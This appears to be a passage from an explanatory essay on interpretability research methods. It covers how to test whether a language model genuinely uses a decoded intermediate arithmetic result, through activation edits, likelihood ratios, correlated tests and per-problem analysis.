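Another check uses pairs of problems with equal answers, as Merin did. For example, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 and (5 + 9) × 3 + 7 both equal 49. If researchers move only the sum 14 from the second problem into the first, replacing 21, the answer should become 14 × 2 + 7 = 35. Moving a stored answer would leave it at 49.

These tests don't rule out the possibility that the edit changes the operands, for example by in effect turning the 4 into a 6. A model that doubles the parts separately would then compute 12 + 34 + 7 = 53, and with a multiplier of 3 it would get 76. A model that used the sum would give the same answers.

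Researchers can remove the directions that encode the operands from the edit. In Merin's experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, editing a sub-answer seemed to change what the model wrote in 30% of pairs, but in only 2% after Merin removed the directions for a digit copied from the question. Researchers can also change the 4 to a 6 directly, at every position, starting at the layer where the sum edit works. If the answer stays at 49, the later layers no longer depend on the 4. Researchers first need to check that the same change works in earlier layers, because otherwise an unchanged answer would be weak evidence.

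### Adding up the evidence

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one explanation over another:

likelihood ratio = P(result if the model uses the sum) / P(result if the sum is a by-product)

If the tests are independent, researchers can multiply the ratios:

odds after the tests = odds before × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × …

These illustrative figures compare use with a by-product:

| Test | Chance of passing if used | Chance of passing if a by-product | Ratio if passed | Ratio if failed |
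|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readout beats controls | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Layers in the right order | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.6 | 0.40 |
| Harder addition has the predicted effect | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2 | 0.57 |
| Wrong sums match wrong answers | 0.70 | 0.10 | 7 | 0.33 |
| Edit works with both multipliers | 0.60 | 0.05 | 12 | 0.42 |

If the model passes every test, the combined ratio is

1.5 × 1.6 × 2 × 7 × 12 ≈ 403.

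If we start from even odds, the combined test results make it about 99.8% likely that the model uses the sum rather than producing it as a by-product. The readout and layer-order tests together multiply the odds by only 2.4, because a by-product would often pass both.

Suppose instead that the edit fails and the model passes every other test. The combined ratio is then 33.6 × 0.42 ≈ 14, which still favours use, because edits often fail for technical reasons. A positive control matters most when the main result is negative, as it is here. If the researchers had shown that the same kind of edit works on similar problems where the model must use the sum, they might expect it to work 95% of the time if the model uses the sum here. A failure would then have a ratio of 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 0.05, and the total would fall to less than 2.

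Researchers should estimate these chances from problems where they know the method, rather than guess them. They can measure how often a by-product passes each test by using sums that the model doesn't need, such as Q when the question asks about P.

Each rival explanation needs its own calculation. A match between wrong sums and wrong answers is 7 times as likely if the model uses the decoded sum as it is if the sum is a by-product. But a probe that works back from the answer would produce a match every time, so against that explanation the ratio is 0.7 / 1 = 0.7, and a match counts slightly against use.

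### When two tests share a direction

Multiplying the ratios assumes that one test passing by mistake doesn't make another more likely to do so. This fails if researchers use the same probe direction to read the sum and to edit it. Suppose the direction partly encodes the operands, and the model doubles each operand separately instead of doubling their sum. If the model misreads an operand, the error looks like a wrong sum carrying through to the answer. If the researchers add the direction to the activations, they change the operands, and the answer changes as predicted. Both tests would pass by mistake for the same reason, which is that the direction partly encodes the operands.

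In the illustrative figures, a by-product passes the error test 10% of the time and the edit test 5% of the time. If the tests are independent, it passes both 0.5% of the time. Now suppose that a by-product which passes the error test has a 40% chance of passing the edit test too, because of the shared direction. It then passes both 0.1 × 0.4 = 4% of the time. If a model that uses the sum still passes both 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of the time, the ratio for the pair is

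0.42 / 0.04 = 10.5

instead of 7 × 12 = 84. The total for all five tests falls from about 403 to about 50, and the edit adds a factor of only 1.5 to what the error test had already established.

Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1950s. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) describes independence between methods as a matter of degree. It calls agreement between very similar methods reliability, and agreement between very different methods validity. In one of its examples, a 1934 study of schoolchildren, the children's ratings of one another for courtesy and for honesty correlated at .74, although these are different traits. Their courtesy ratings correlated at only .13 with a word-association test also meant to measure courtesy. Much of the agreement between the courtesy and honesty ratings therefore probably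 came from the rating method, perhaps because children gave classmates they liked high ratings on everything.

Decoders can agree for the same kind of reason. Gurnee and colleagues found that the vectors of the logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens become almost identical in a model's last few layers. If all three show "49" there, this is in effect one reading. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda expects readings from the Jacobian lens and from natural language autoencoders to be correlated too, because both methods depend on how the model represents words. He still thinks their agreement supports each method somewhat, which seems right because they differ from each other more than the lenses do.

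Campbell and Fiske also argued that a measure can be invalid because it agrees too well with measures of something else. In the arithmetic study, researchers could check how often two decoders err on the same trials when both read the needed sum, and how often one decoder errs on both the needed sum and the unneeded sum in the same trial. If the second overlap is as large as the first, the errors may come mostly from the decoder or the prompt and provide little evidence about the sum.

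The remedy for a shared direction is to read and edit with separate methods, built from different problems. The best direction for reading a value can also differ from the best direction for changing it. For example, one number in the activation might hold the sum plus an unrelated signal, while another holds only that signal. Subtracting the second number from the first gives the sum. But the natural way to raise the sum by 2 is to add 2 to the first number and leave the second alone. An edit along the reading direction would also lower the second number, which the model may use for something else.

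Sadeghi and Becker found this kind of difference in three models. They compared directions for truthfulness and sentiment, scaling each edit so that all of them disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. The direction that detected a concept best was never the one that changed the model's behaviour most. The best directions for editing were closer to the difference between the average activations for each class.

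The average difference isn't the best edit in every case. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studied which of two conflicting instructions Llama 3.1 8B follows. An average-difference direction separated the cases best but scored only 0.156 on the study's measure of successful steering, compared with 0.530 for a direction averaged from several probes. Steering with the average-difference direction also made the model refuse and repeat itself. Neither study tested numbers, so an arithmetic study should compare several kinds of edit on its second group of problems.

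### Analysing each problem separately

A model may add first on some problems and use a shortcut on others. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025) found that the logit lens ranked the intermediate result first on 2,799 of 4,401 arithmetic prompts (63.6%) in LLaMA 3.2-3B. On the others, the model may have used a different method, or the lens may have failed to detect the intermediate result. An average over all the prompts can't distinguish these possibilities, just as Siegler's average response times couldn't show that children were mixing strategies.

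Suppose a model adds first on 600 of 1,000 problems and takes a shortcut on the other 400. When it adds first, the decoder shows the sum 90% of the time, and replacing the sum changes the answer as predicted 80% of the time. When it takes a shortcut, the decoder shows the sum 25% of the time, but replacing it never changes the answer as predicted. Overall, the decoder shows the sum on 640 problems, and replacing it changes the answer as predicted on 480.

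A different model might treat every problem alike and use the sum only weakly, so that the edit works 48% of the time whether or not the decoder shows the sum. Its totals would be the same, but sorting the problems by readout separates the two models:

| | Edit works, mixture of routes | Edit works, same route every time |
|---|---|---|
| Sum readable (640 problems) | 432 (68%) | 307 (48%) |
| Sum not readable (360 problems) | 48 (13%) | 173 (48%) |

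The pattern in the middle column could also appear if some numbers have better vectors, which would make them easier both to read and to edit. Researchers can check this by comparing only problems with the same sum. If the edit still works more often when 21 is readable than when it isn't, the quality of the vector for 21 can't fully explain the pattern.

In this example, the decoder shows the sum on 640 problems, and the model uses it on 540 of them, so a single decoded sum has about an 84% chance of being a step the model used. On the other 100 problems, the sum is an unused by-product, even though the model usually adds first.

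Unlike a child, a model keeps no memory of a problem from one run to the next, so researchers can run each problem with and without an edit and use the unedited run as the control.

### What to do when the tests disagree

A decoder may be able to read the sum even when changing it has no effect on the answer. Merin found a clear case of this in Qwen2.5-7B, with questions about the capital of the country where a city is located. The model used the country represented at the city's name, but not the copy at the last word of the prompt. At the city's name, replacing just the country with another changed the answer to the other country's capital in 79% of pairs. At the last word, a decoder could identify the unstated country at least 92% of the time from layer 12 onwards, but replacing the whole activation there had no effect on the answer through layer 20.

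If a decoder can read 21 at some position but editing it there doesn't change the answer, the next test is to replace the whole activation at that position with one from a problem with a different sum. This test doesn't depend on having the right vector. If the answer still doesn't change, but the same kind of replacement at the operands does change it, the claim that the model uses that copy of the sum is false. To reject the broader claim that the model uses the sum at all, researchers would have to test the other positions too.

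The tests can also conflict when replacing 21 with 23 changes the answer to 53, but without an edit, the answer matches the decoder's wrong sums no more often than in the shuffled baseline. The wrong readings may be the decoder's mistakes, or the edit may act through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Researchers can take trials where the decoder shows 22 and the model prints 51, and change the 22 back to 21. If the model then prints 49, the wrong sum probably caused the error. They should also repeat the error test with another, separately trained decoder, and keep only the trials where both decoders show the same wrong sum. If the answers still don't match the wrong sums and the correction doesn't work either, there is strong reason to doubt that the model normally uses this value. The edit would then show only that researchers can change the answer by changing the value.

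Sometimes 21, 42 and 49 appear in the right order, but changing 21 does not change the answer. Because 21 may be a by-product even when the order is right, the next step is to change 42. If replacing 42 with 46 gives 53, the editing method works on this problem and the model uses the product. The model may have reached 42 by doubling the numbers separately, in which case replacing 8 with 12 should also give 53, since 12 + 34 + 7 = 53. If it does, and changing 21 does not affect the answer at any layer, the original claim is refuted. If changing 42 also has no effect, the edit may be at fault, and the result is unclear.

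The model may also behave as if it uses a sum that no decoder can find. For example, it might make more errors on harder additions, and its wrong answers might mostly be off by a multiple of *c*. A failed probe is poor evidence that the value is absent. At the end of the prompt, Merin's standard probes read a copied digit at most 27% of the time, although comparing prompts that differed only in that digit showed that it was there. A probe trained on those comparisons identified the digit about 80–90% of the time on average in three of the four models.

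Researchers can use the same method to look for the sum, by varying *a* and *b* while keeping the rest of the prompt fixed. A linear probe can compute the sum itself from copies of the two digits, so they should look for something it can't compute from those copies, such as whether the sum is odd or even. They should also change the plus sign to a minus sign and check whether the value they decode changes from *a* + *b* to *a* − *b*. If they find the sum, they can then edit it. If they don't, the behaviour may still be good evidence that the model adds first, but the original claim was about a decoded step, and they haven't found one.
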